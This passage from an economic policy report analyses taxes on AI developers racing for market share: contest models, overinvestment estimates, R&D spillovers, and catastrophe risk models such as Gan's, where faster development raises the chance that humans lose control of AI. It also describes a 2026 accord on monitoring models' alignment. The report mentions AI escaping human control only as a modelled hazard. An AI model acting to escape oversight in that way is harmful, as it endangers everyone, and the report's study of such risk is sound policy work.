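McClure and Lee object on different grounds, arguing that luxuries often become ordinary goods. Ford's Model T cost $850 in 1909, when few people who weren't wealthy bought one. By 1924 the price was about $260 and nearly half of American households had one. Mobile phones followed a similar path. In this view, rich customers pay for the early experiments, and everybody else gets a cheaper and better product later. Taxing the first customers might spare their neighbours some envy but delay the cheaper, better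 version.

Frank had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2006. He argued that a tax on consumption would move some spending into investment without reducing the total. Makers of capital goods innovate too, and more investment would leave more money for research. In the long run, incomes would grow faster, and consumption would rise above what it would have been without the tax. Frank answered the complaint that such taxes discourage work by saying that people who compete for rank already work too much.

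McClure and Lee reply that the two kinds of innovation depend on each other. Companies invest in better machines because they expect to sell what the machines make, and they cannot simply turn a luxury car factory into something else. They also mention a suggestion that high taxes on consumption would push people to seek status in less productive ways, such as cultivating the contacts that get a child into an elite university.

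Neither side measures how much innovation luxury buyers pay for. This benefit is a spillover, which lowers the right tax but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Frank's plan also wouldn't single out a new product such as the Model T, since it taxes a household's total spending. But a 70% rate on the biggest spenders would still fall on the people most likely to buy expensive new products.

Frank's answer about investment does not help the case for taxing AI developers. When consumers buy fewer yachts, the money can go into research and equipment. Developers in an AI race already spend largely on research and equipment, so taxing that spending could well reduce investment. Supporters of the tax would have to show that this investment is worth less to society than it costs.

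### What changes when the competitors are companies

The number α also applies to companies. In the consumer model, it is the fraction of the benefit from one more dollar of spending that comes at other people's expense. In the contest for a fixed $90bn, everything a developer gains by spending one more dollar comes from its rivals, so α is one and the formula gives a 100% revenue tax. Real research also creates new value, so α would be lower.

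A consumer is also too small to affect the average, while each developer in the contest has a third of the market. When a developer spends more, part of its gain comes from the share it already had, so it has a reason for restraint that the consumer lacks.

The two models also differ in what taxpayers can deduct. Workers give up free time to earn an extra dollar, and they can't deduct that lost time, so an income tax on wages works like a revenue tax. A company can deduct most of its costs. If developers can deduct all their costs and want only money, a 40% profits tax has no effect on the race, even though the 40% income tax corrects status competition among workers.

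Then there is the question of whether the harm should count. Many people would hesitate to tax one person because another is envious. It helps to split the consumer's well-being into two parts:

c − αC = (1 − α)c + α(c − C).

The first part is the usefulness of the goods, and the second is the pleasure or pain of rank. When everyone spends the same amount, the second part is zero. A government that disregards pride and envy would therefore choose the same 40% tax, because people still work to gain rank and none of them gains any. There is no case for the tax only if the government counts the pride of the person who moves ahead but ignores the envy of the person left behind.

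A rival's lost profit is plainly a real loss to its shareholders, although customers gain whatever part of it comes from price cuts.

Developers' motives are more varied than those in either model. A developer that leads may find it easier to hire researchers and raise money, both of which eventually bring in profit. It may also want influence over how other companies and governments handle the dangers of AI. That motive is hard to count in a welfare calculation. Two developers can each believe the world is safer if they lead, but they cannot both be right, so adding up the value they put on leading would overstate the benefit.

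Ownership gives some evidence about these aims. Vipra and Korinek (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, describe OpenAI's structure in early 2024, before its 2025 restructuring. A non-profit held a majority of the business, and outside investors' returns were capped at an agreed multiple of their investment, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. The reported cap on Microsoft's first $1bn was 100 times the investment, so Microsoft had an investor's usual interest in higher profits until it had received $100bn on that investment. OpenAI was also among several developers whose stated mission was to build AI that could do any mental task a person can, and they may value that goal in ways their sales don't reflect.

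Anthropic's investors at the time included Amazon and Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI lab Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic. When Google takes a profitable customer from Anthropic, Alphabet's stake in Anthropic loses a little value, which slightly weakens the incentive to steal business.

Google and Meta can use better models in products that earned money long before the AI race. Vipra and Korinek report that Meta had also released its Llama models for others to adapt. A model that a company gives away brings in few direct sales to tax, even if the company gains from it elsewhere. We cannot infer from ownership alone how much any of the four would pay to lead, beyond the money it expects to make.

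### A contest for more than money

The three-developer contest can show what such a motive would do to each tax. Suppose that leading has a non-monetary value of M = $90bn to each developer, in addition to the $90bn of prize money, V. A developer with a third of the total spending gets a third of the money and a one-in-three chance to lead, which it values at $30bn. With a revenue tax r and a spending tax c, each of n identical developers spends

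x = (n − 1)/n² × [(1 − r)V + M]/(1 + c).

As before, the revenue tax reduces only the money, V, while the spending tax makes both V and M more expensive to pursue. The table is an original calculation in billions of dollars, and its second column of figures includes only money.

| | Spending, each | Cash profit after tax, each | Tax revenue, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| 25% revenue tax | 35 | −12.5 | 22.5 |
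| 33⅓% spending tax | 30 | −10 | 30 |
| 25% profits tax, full deduction | 46.7 | −12.5 | −12.5 |

Without a tax, each developer spends $40bn, twice as much as when it wanted only money. It loses $10bn in cash and accepts the loss because it values its chance of leading at $30bn.

The revenue tax and the spending tax no longer reduce spending equally. A 25% revenue tax takes $22.5bn, or only an eighth, of the combined $180bn prize, so each developer cuts its spending by an eighth, to $35bn. The spending tax still cuts spending by a quarter, to $30bn. A revenue tax would need a rate of 50% to have the same effect. Even a 100% revenue tax would leave each developer spending $20bn for the sake of leading.

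The profits tax now makes the race worse. When developers competed only for money, the tax on the prize and the deduction for costs cancelled out. But the value of leading is untaxed, so each developer's combined reward falls by only an eighth while its costs fall by a quarter. Each developer's spending rises by a sixth, to $46.7bn, and the government ends up paying the three developers $12.5bn in total.

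This result holds only if a developer can deduct its losses from other profits or get a refund from the government. A start-up that can do neither would get nothing back and would keep spending $40bn. The tax would then help a developer inside a large, profitable company outspend the start-up, adding to the advantage that Katz and Rosenberg found corporate taxation gives established firms.

Investors may also refuse to fund a lead that never earns back its cost. If all three developers have to break even, and they still divide the market equally, each can spend at most the $30bn it receives. A 25% revenue tax or a 33⅓% spending tax then lowers that limit to $22.5bn, while a profits tax leaves it at $30bn because there is no profit to tax. A developer's wish to lead therefore weakens the effect of a revenue tax most when its owners will cover its losses.

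### How people behave when they fall behind

The formulas assume that developers choose their spending once and calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can watch a rival. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. Each round, players chose either safe development, which moved their company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

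The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. A winner or joint winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback grew with the proportion of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of average length, which was nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 points if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60% and seven if it was 90%. Participants in all three groups still chose unsafe development often.

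The data did not support the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Participants made unsafe choices no more often when the maximum risk was 60% than when it was 90%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The more interesting findings came from unplanned analyses. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. When both had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The effect of being ahead was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. It also seems to have vanished or reversed for players who had just made an unsafe choice. There is therefore better evidence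 that the rival's last move influences players than that falling behind does, despite the paper's title.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment could not compare racing with working alone. It also cannot show whether people value leading for its own sake, because the winner received 100 points, far more than the one or two available in a typical round. The participants risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer in a hurry may endanger others.

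If developers respond to one another in a similar way, a tax that slows one of them could lead the others to slow down too. A tax that missed one developer would lose some of this effect, because the others might still cut corners to keep up with that developer.

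## Estimates of how far AI investment exceeds the efficient level

To set a corrective tax, a government has to know how far developers' spending is from the efficient level. The most direct estimate for AI comes from *The AI investment race* by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the BIS. It puts AI investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level in its baseline and about three times that level when demand is less elastic, meaning customers buy only a little more when prices fall. Research on companies in general points towards a subsidy instead.

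### A race for a few dominant positions

In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, firms compete for a few dominant positions that bring in most of the market's revenue. They can invest early to gain a head start, and they finance part of this investment with debt and with stakes in one another. Business stealing leads them to invest more than the technology's return to society justifies. The rush to invest early also makes a bust more likely, and the boom lasts only if AI turns out to be very productive.

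The number of winning positions affects how much firms spend on the race. Clark and Riis's 1996 paper, which *The AI investment race* cites, models contests in which prizes are awarded one at a time and each winner drops out before the next award. If the $90bn prize from the earlier example is split into two positions worth $45bn each, this method implies that each of the three developers spends $12.5bn instead of $20bn, because only one of them can lose. With ten developers, the split has a much smaller effect, reducing total spending from $81bn to $76bn.

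Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's parameters using company accounts and disclosed deals. These sources record what firms spend, earn and borrow, but not how much of a firm's revenue would otherwise have gone to a rival. The estimate of overspending therefore also depends on how the model represents the contest between firms.

Wachter and Wachter put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $226bn in 2024, $381bn in 2025 and a forecast $755bn in 2026. If all of the 2026 spending were AI investment and it were 1.5 times the efficient level, that level would be about $503bn, a third more than the companies spent in 2025. If it were three times the efficient level, that level would be about $252bn, slightly more than they spent in 2024. So even if the baseline estimate is right, a very large and rapid build-out could be efficient.

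### Whose gains count as efficient

Estimates of overspending depend on whether "efficient" counts customers' gains. The falling surplus that Lichtenberg described comes from the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, which uses Rungcharoenkitkul's model. This surplus excludes customers' gains and subtracts debt service, although interest is a transfer from borrowers to lenders. It could turn negative in a scenario where AI is half as productive as firms expected and some of their financing unwinds.

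It therefore measures financial danger reasonably well but waste poorly. The 50% estimate compares investment with the technology's return to society, so it may use a broader measure than the chart does.

A standard model of competition, separate from the BIS one, shows how much the result depends on whether customers' gains are counted. Suppose three developers build computing capacity at the same cost and sell it at whatever price clears the market, and customers buy 2% more when the price falls by 1%. The developers then build 2.8 times the capacity that would maximise their combined profit, but 31% less than the capacity that would maximise profit and customers' gains together.

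If customers buy only 1.33% more for each 1% fall in price, the first ratio rises to 4.3, because extra capacity pushes the price down further. The shortfall on the broader measure barely changes, at 32%. Less elastic demand therefore makes competition look more wasteful to developers as a group, even when it is still good for everyone taken together. Rungcharoenkitkul's higher estimate for less elastic demand would be a stronger case for a tax if it held with customers' gains fully counted.

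### Tax rates implied by the estimates

The summary and abstract of *The AI investment race* do not mention a tax. For AI, the BIS annual report recommends investing in skills and energy infrastructure, using competition policy to spread the gains more widely, and supervising the financial links between AI firms and their lenders more closely.

The rates below are this report's own illustration, based on the simple contest. A revenue tax r and a spending tax c multiply each developer's spending by (1 − r)/(1 + c). To bring investment down to the efficient level, this multiplier has to be two-thirds if investment is 1.5 times that level, and one-third if it is three times that level.

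| | Investment 1.5 times efficient | Investment 3 times efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Spending tax | 50% | 200% |
| Revenue tax | 33⅓% | 66⅔% |
| Profits tax, half of spending deductible | 50% | 80% |
| Profits tax, full deduction and refunds | No rate works | No rate works |
| Spending tax, stronger response | 22% | 73% |
| Revenue tax, stronger response | 18% | 42% |

The first four rows assume that identical developers compete only for money, that none of them leaves, and that the tax covers all their spending or all their revenue. A compute tax that covered only half of their costs would need a rate of at least 100% in the first column and 400% in the second.

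Those rows also assume a fixed prize, which fits the estimates badly because the efficient amount of spending would then be close to zero. A positive efficient level implies that the prize grows with investment. A tax that reduces investment then also shrinks the prize, which reduces investment further, so a lower rate is enough. In the earlier patent race, developers invested 2.7 times the efficient amount. The simple rule would give a spending tax of 173%, but the correct rate was 133%.

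The last two rows assume a stronger response, in which spending changes with the square of the multiplier. A small tax then reduces spending by about twice as much as in the simple contest, and the baseline estimate supports a spending tax of 22% instead of 50%. Nobody has measured how strongly AI developers would respond, so even an exact estimate of overspending would leave a wide range of possible tax rates.

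### Models that lose value when rivals improve

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build a theory of the AI industry on the way a model loses commercial value when rivals improve theirs. They describe a developer's stock of capability, K, by the equation

change in K = new capability − δK,

where δ is the rate at which the existing stock loses value. In most economic models, δ is a fixed number that stands for wear and ageing. Here it rises when rivals advance, because customers care how a model compares with the alternatives. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Their simulation, which uses calibrated parameters, also produces the effect.

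Suppose three equally capable developers split a market of fixed size in proportion to capability, so each has a third. If two of them double their capability, the other developer's share falls to a fifth, and it loses 40% of its revenue. To regain its original share, it has to double its capability too.

Zhang and Zhang compare this pressure to an "innovation tax", by which they mean a cost of competing rather than a tax collected by a government. They also describe the harm to rivals as a pecuniary externality, meaning that it works through prices and demand, so customers' gains may offset it. In the example, every customer ends up with a model twice as capable.

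Fast obsolescence can also lead to too little investment. A developer stops earning from a model when a better one replaces it, but the replacement may build on what the first developer learned. Society then benefits from the research for longer than the developer that paid for it does.

Zhang and Zhang also find that cheaper AI leads software companies to build agents that use much more computing power, for example by reasoning for longer, so total spending on compute rises as its price falls. If demand is that elastic, the BIS estimate of 1.5 is more relevant to AI than the estimate of 3. They also find that user feedback can push the market towards a single winner. Better models attract more users, whose feedback improves the models further, and if this effect is strong enough, a market of evenly matched firms does not last. That would support Rungcharoenkitkul's assumption that a few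 firms take most of the revenue.

### What investment reveals about expected productivity

Wachter and Wachter use the five companies' spending to infer what the companies must believe. They start from the $155bn that the companies invested in 2022, before the boom, and assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If the 2022 investment only replaced old equipment, the companies owned about $620bn of AI equipment. Between 2024 and 2027, they will invest an estimated $2,452bn, or 3.95 times that stock.

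In the model, the best amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. Suppose that productivity becomes m times as high and the companies expand at once. They replace a quarter of the old stock, add m − 1 times that stock, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. This gives

0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m = 3.95,

so m is about 2.7. If the AI sector's productivity rises by less than this, the investment loses money on average.

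In Wachter and Wachter's model, GDP is about 5% higher by 2030 even if no further breakthrough follows. This is far more optimistic than estimates that add up AI's effects on particular tasks. Wachter and Wachter contrast it with one such estimate, by Daron Acemoglu, in which AI raises productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes the 5% scenario as the most useful for decisions but cautions that it depends on strong assumptions, including about market power.

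Wachter and Wachter warn that companies in a winner-take-all race may invest too much, as Dasgupta and Stiglitz showed in 1980. They therefore repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity is still large, from 2.0 times at Amazon to 6.1 times at Oracle.

This repetition doesn't rule out overspending. In the simple contest, a company that expects the AI market to be 2.7 times as profitable will invest 2.7 times as much, even if most of its extra profit will come at rivals' expense.

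Another original calculation applies Wachter and Wachter's formula to the BIS estimates. If the efficient investment over the four years was $2,452bn divided by 1.5, the sector would have to become 1.9 times as productive to justify it, instead of 2.7 times. Dividing by three gives 1.2 times. It is impossible to tell from spending figures alone whether the technology makes the sector 2.7 times as productive, or makes it 1.9 times as productive and sets off a race.

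Market power could also mean that the true rise in productivity exceeds 2.7 times, because a company protecting a monopoly invests less than the technology would justify.

### Evidence that companies do too little research

The best-known attempt to measure spillovers and business stealing together is *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen. The two effects are hard to separate because a company may both learn from a competitor's research and lose customers because of it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated them by measuring how close companies were in technology, based on the fields in which they held patents, and in products, based on the industries in which they made their sales. IBM and Intel, for example, patented in similar fields but mostly sold different products.

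Bloom and colleagues studied a panel of American firms from 1981 to 2001. For each firm, they added up other firms' research twice, first giving more weight to firms with similar technology and then to firms with similar products. More research by firms with similar technology raised a firm's patents, productivity and stock market value, while more research by product rivals lowered its market value. Firms in a promising field might all do more research at once, which could look like a spillover, so they also used changes in federal and state tax credits, which altered the cost of research for reasons unrelated to the field's promise.

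Both effects were real, but spillovers were much larger. An extra dollar of research brought society a gross return of about 55% a year, while the company that paid for it earned about 21%, including what it took from rivals. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019), by Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, extended the data to 2015 and found that spillovers had not faded in the later years, with returns of about 58% to society and 14% to the company.

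If the ratio between the two returns stayed constant as research grew, a government would have to subsidize about 62% of research costs on the first set of estimates, and 76% on the second, for companies to take the full return to society into account. Anyone who proposes a 50% tax on AI spending therefore has to explain why AI is so different from average American corporate research.

One reason is that much of the money in the AI race buys chips and buildings. A new training method can help every developer that learns of it, but other developers learn little when Microsoft adds another data center. A large training run falls in between, since it uses computing power and also teaches the developer something.

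Leading AI developers are also unusually close competitors, with similar technology and similar products. Both spillovers and business stealing may therefore be stronger among them than in the average industry, and estimates for the average industry don't establish which increases more. Secrecy also affects spillovers, because a developer can keep a training method to itself rather than disclose it in a patent. But leaks are common, and Zhang and Zhang mention distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model.

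### Cheap imitation and value that developers don't capture

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that followers can catch up with leading AI developers cheaply. If they are right, being first is worth less than the contest models assume, and part of a leader's spending helps its competitors.

Suppose developers in the three-developer contest can imitate each other, so that each dollar one spends improves its rivals' models by a quarter as much as its own. Spending then gives a developer less of an advantage over its rivals, and each one spends $10bn instead of $20bn. If the figure is half instead of a quarter, spending falls to $5bn each. Imitation can therefore reduce spending as a tax would, and adding a tax set for a race without imitation could push useful research too low.

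Cheap imitation does not necessarily slow the race, though. The Stanford Economic Review article suggested that a leader whose advantage lasts only a few months may spend heavily to renew it. Imitation also matters less if customers find it hard to leave. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) consider the possibility that switching costs let established AI companies stay dominant even when better alternatives appear.

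Caixin Global's argument that developers capture little of the value they create also supports a subsidy, and past booms offer examples. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) points out that the fibre-optic cables of the dotcom boom later carried broadband, and that server capacity that looked excessive in 2001 was essential by 2005. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) makes a similar point about the railways, which were valuable to society even where investors had overpaid. The BIS annual report describes the canal, railway and dotcom booms as attracting more capital than commercial returns could justify. Such investments can still be well worth making for society as a whole.

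Kshirsagar and Chen doubt that AI will repeat the pattern. After the telecoms bust of 2001, newcomers could buy long-lived networks at very low prices. AI chips have short useful lives, so newcomers would gain much less from a glut of them. At the 25% annual depreciation that Wachter and Wachter assume, surplus chips from 2026 would keep only about a third of their value by 2030. Buildings and power connections last longer, and what researchers learned may last longer still.

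According to the Taipei Times article, dotcom companies raised money mainly by selling shares, so the bust never threatened the wider financial system. AI companies borrow more, so a bust could impose losses on people who had no part in the race.

### When the right tax becomes a subsidy

The BIS estimates imply a break-even point for the tax if the benefit to society of the last dollar invested falls in inverse proportion to total spending. At 1.5 times the efficient level, that dollar produces about 67 cents of benefit, so the right policy is a subsidy if the estimate omits more than 33 cents of spillovers and gains to users. At three times the efficient level, the dollar produces 33 cents, and the omitted benefits would have to exceed 67 cents to justify a subsidy.

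Bloom and colleagues found that each dollar of private return to research came with about $2.60 of return to society, which would easily pass both thresholds. The thresholds are harder to pass for spending on chips, because the main omitted benefit is what customers gain from cheaper or better AI. The estimates may already include some of that gain. A shared risk of catastrophe, by contrast, would make the right tax higher.

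A single tax or subsidy rate for all AI spending could be wrong for both research and hardware. Suppose that 30 cents of a developer's last dollar go to research, which returns $2.60 to society for each dollar spent, and 70 cents go to hardware, which returns 50 cents per dollar. The whole dollar then returns $1.13, which suggests a small subsidy, but society would do better to tax the hardware and subsidise the research. A compute tax can target hardware, while a revenue tax reduces the reward for both. A compute tax would still be imperfect, because researchers need computing power for their experiments, so it would slow some of the work that the subsidy was meant to encourage.

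## Taxes when rival developers share a risk of catastrophe

The estimates of overspending compare developers' investment with its returns, so they leave out the risk that faster development ends in a catastrophe, for example because humans lose control of an AI system. A developer that speeds up adds to this risk for its rivals and everyone else as well as itself. The added risk to others is a hazard externality, and it can justify a tax even if AI investment is otherwise at the right level. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list the risks of rapid frontier development among AI's externalities, along with environmental pressure on local communities and the displacement of workers. They argue that each tax has to match a specific harm.

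### Speed, safety and the value of a month

Gan models a period in which AI does more and more of the work of AI research. The period begins when a model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when a model outperforms human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research, which makes models stronger. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the developers choose, so a slower developer has more compute when it reaches each stage. Cutting the capability research share from 50% to 25% therefore lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.

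The danger comes partly from using a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces both risks. If developers slow down, they know more when they reach each stage, but they also spend longer at it. Gan calls the net benefit of a month's delay the "value of a month". At the racing pace it is 8.3%, so one more month of delay for everyone would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

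A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. A head start improves the odds of winning, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of the prize.

Suppose all three developers put half of their compute into research and one considers arriving a month earlier. Only one of the three would be speeding up, so the hazard rises by a third of 8.3%, which lowers that developer's expected payoff by about 2.75%. Getting its money a month sooner adds 0.25%. Its chance of winning also rises from 33.3% to 35%, which is worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of an expected payoff of 2B. The two gains total 2.75%, equal to the loss, so the developer has no reason to go faster or slower.

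It has ignored two losses to its rivals, which face the same extra 2.75% hazard and also have worse odds of winning the prize. A common rule that set one research share for all three would take both into account. Nobody would gain an advantage by speeding up, and the only private benefit left would be the 0.25% from earlier payment. In general, with N developers, the race settles where the value of a month is

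Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

and the best common rule for the developers settles where it is r. Here r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake (one half). The first term comes to 0.75% and the second, which is the contest, to 7.5%.

| | Research share | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
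|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each counts the whole hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, hazard externality remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Research continues even when it gets only 0.06% of compute. Compute grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end that share would be more than three times the research compute a racing developer starts with.

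The common rule maximises only the developers' joint payoff. It leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everybody else, so the pace it sets isn't necessarily the best for society.

### How much of the gap the contest explains

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to its level under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it causes reacts three times as strongly to any reward for speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap.

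If development at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 69% of the gap when it is removed before the hazard externality and 20% when it is removed after. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality is slightly more important.

Gan describes these inputs as scenarios rather than estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing developers would put half of their compute into research. Earlier payment and the hazard externality explain little of that speed, so the contest had to account for the rest. Its large role is therefore partly a result of how Gan set κ. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5–10%, although not for a full-speed race in particular. At risks below about 12%, Gan's method fails because the other forces alone would push the research share above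 one half.

### Which taxes would slow this race

Gan does not model taxes, so the table is this report's own inference from the formula above and from Gan's results for prizes and races of other sizes.

| Tax | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Two-thirds of the prize | 8% | 49% |
| The whole prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| The same fraction of the prize and of B | 50% | 75% |
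| One-sixth of B only | 75% | 79% |

A tax on the prize weakens developers' incentive to compete. But even a 100% rate leaves the risk twice as high as under the common rule, because each developer still ignores the danger to the other two.

The last two rows may be more relevant to policy, since few real taxes fall only on the winner's extra gain. In the earlier research contest, a revenue tax slowed developers because they still bore the full cost of their spending. In Gan's model, the drawback of speed is a greater chance of losing everything. A tax on all of a developer's value reduces its potential losses and gains by the same fraction, so it doesn't change how fast the developer moves. A tax on B alone makes the race faster, because developers have less to lose. Real developers both spend money and take risks, so a revenue tax would probably slow them, but by less than the simple contest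 implies.

A charge on research compute could substitute for both forces, since it directly raises the cost of speed. To produce the same pace as the common rule, the charge would have to equal about 2.7% of a developer's expected payoff for each month gained. About 2.5 percentage points would offset the better odds of winning that come with speed. The rest would cover the hazard to the other two developers, which is small at that slow pace. The danger to people outside the industry would justify a higher charge.

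### When scarcer resources make AI more dangerous

Gan fixes safety research at 5% of compute, so a charge cannot reduce that share. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance that AGI ends in disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value.

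Below that number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that firms with few rivals may use extra resources partly for safety. A tax on resources would then delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Above the critical number, even the firm that achieves AGI can expect to lose from it. Firms race anyway because a rival's catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. In that case, the tax would delay AGI and make it safer.

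The critical number depends on how the prize compares with the danger, and both are very uncertain. A tax could also drive out enough developers to bring the industry below that number. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give an exact condition for dearer compute to help. In their model, a system's performance grows with compute to the power β. Safety, measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, grows with safety compute to the power α and falls with performance to the power θ. If a developer halves all its compute, its safety is multiplied by

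2^(θβ − α).

Suppose α and β are both one half and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster. Halving compute raises that chance to about 83% if safety gets much harder as performance improves (θ = 1.5), but lowers it to about 77% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold in simulations where two identical developers choose how to divide their compute. There, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

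They also note that there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so it is hard to say whether AI meets their condition. Their model leaves out time, which in Gan's model is the main benefit of delay. If safety knowledge comes mostly from months of experience, a compute tax looks better than the condition suggests. If it comes mostly from large experiments, a tax that also covered safety research would be risky.

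Charging developers different prices can do more harm than charging them all a high price. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large subsidy to a single developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may instead lead the others to cut corners to catch up. A compute tax that missed one foreign developer would give it this kind of modest advantage.

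Jensen concludes in a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that changing the price of compute alone is not especially promising. Taxes or subsidies that depend on how developers behave, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work better.

### When firms stop racing

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two rivals would voluntarily stop developing more advanced technology. In their model, this development creates the risk of disaster, and a firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has already built. If another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% while its rival stood still, at a 1% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the risk has risen to match the gain, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

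If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past this point, though both go at least as far as a monopolist would. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may race until there is a disaster, because neither can count on a prompt response. The same can happen if they have too little trust in each other's rationality. Better monitoring doesn't always help, since a firm that can quickly detect a stop may prefer to wait for its rival to stop first.

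A flat-rate profits tax would not change when these firms stop, because the next advance would still raise their profits by 3%. A charge for each month of further development would make them stop sooner. Neither tax would solve the problem of detecting a secret programme.

A bigger catastrophe need not make developers more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of a shared loss drops out of the decision about when to deploy a system, because a developer that waits suffers the same loss when its rival goes first. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates the result in two formulas. Let I be the cost of deploying first, S the second developer's share of the market, q the chance that deployment is safe, and D each developer's loss in a catastrophe. The developers race once the market is worth

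I / [(1 − 2S)q],

although the leader expects to lose money until it is worth

[I + (1 − q)D] / [(1 − S)q].

With a cost of $10bn, a 20% share for the second developer, a 90% chance of safety and a catastrophe costing $100bn, the race starts when the market is worth $18.5bn, but the leader breaks even only at $27.8bn. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe raises the break-even point to $41.7bn and leaves the start of the race unchanged. If the second developer received a third of the market and the catastrophe still cost $100bn, both values would be $33.3bn, and nobody would deploy at an expected loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes sharing the prize this way through windfall clauses, which are promises to give away part of very large profits. A tax on the leader's extra gain should have a similar effect.

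In Gan's model, developers respond to danger because each one lowers its own risk by slowing down, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a developer that slows down only lets its rival cause the same danger. The effect of a tax therefore depends partly on whether one developer's restraint makes anyone safer.

### The White House accord

American policy has so far relied on voluntary safety controls. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports that the meeting followed suggestions from technology executives to slow frontier development or risk losing control of it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums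 up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

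The accord allows that Congress may later turn these steps into law. For now, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains, it imposes no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it, and sets no detailed audit standards. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that some enforcement is possible, because the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that broke its public promise.

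Gan finds that the accord does not slow the race, because each developer can still choose its research share and gains as much as before by speeding up. Making the accord legally binding would not change that.

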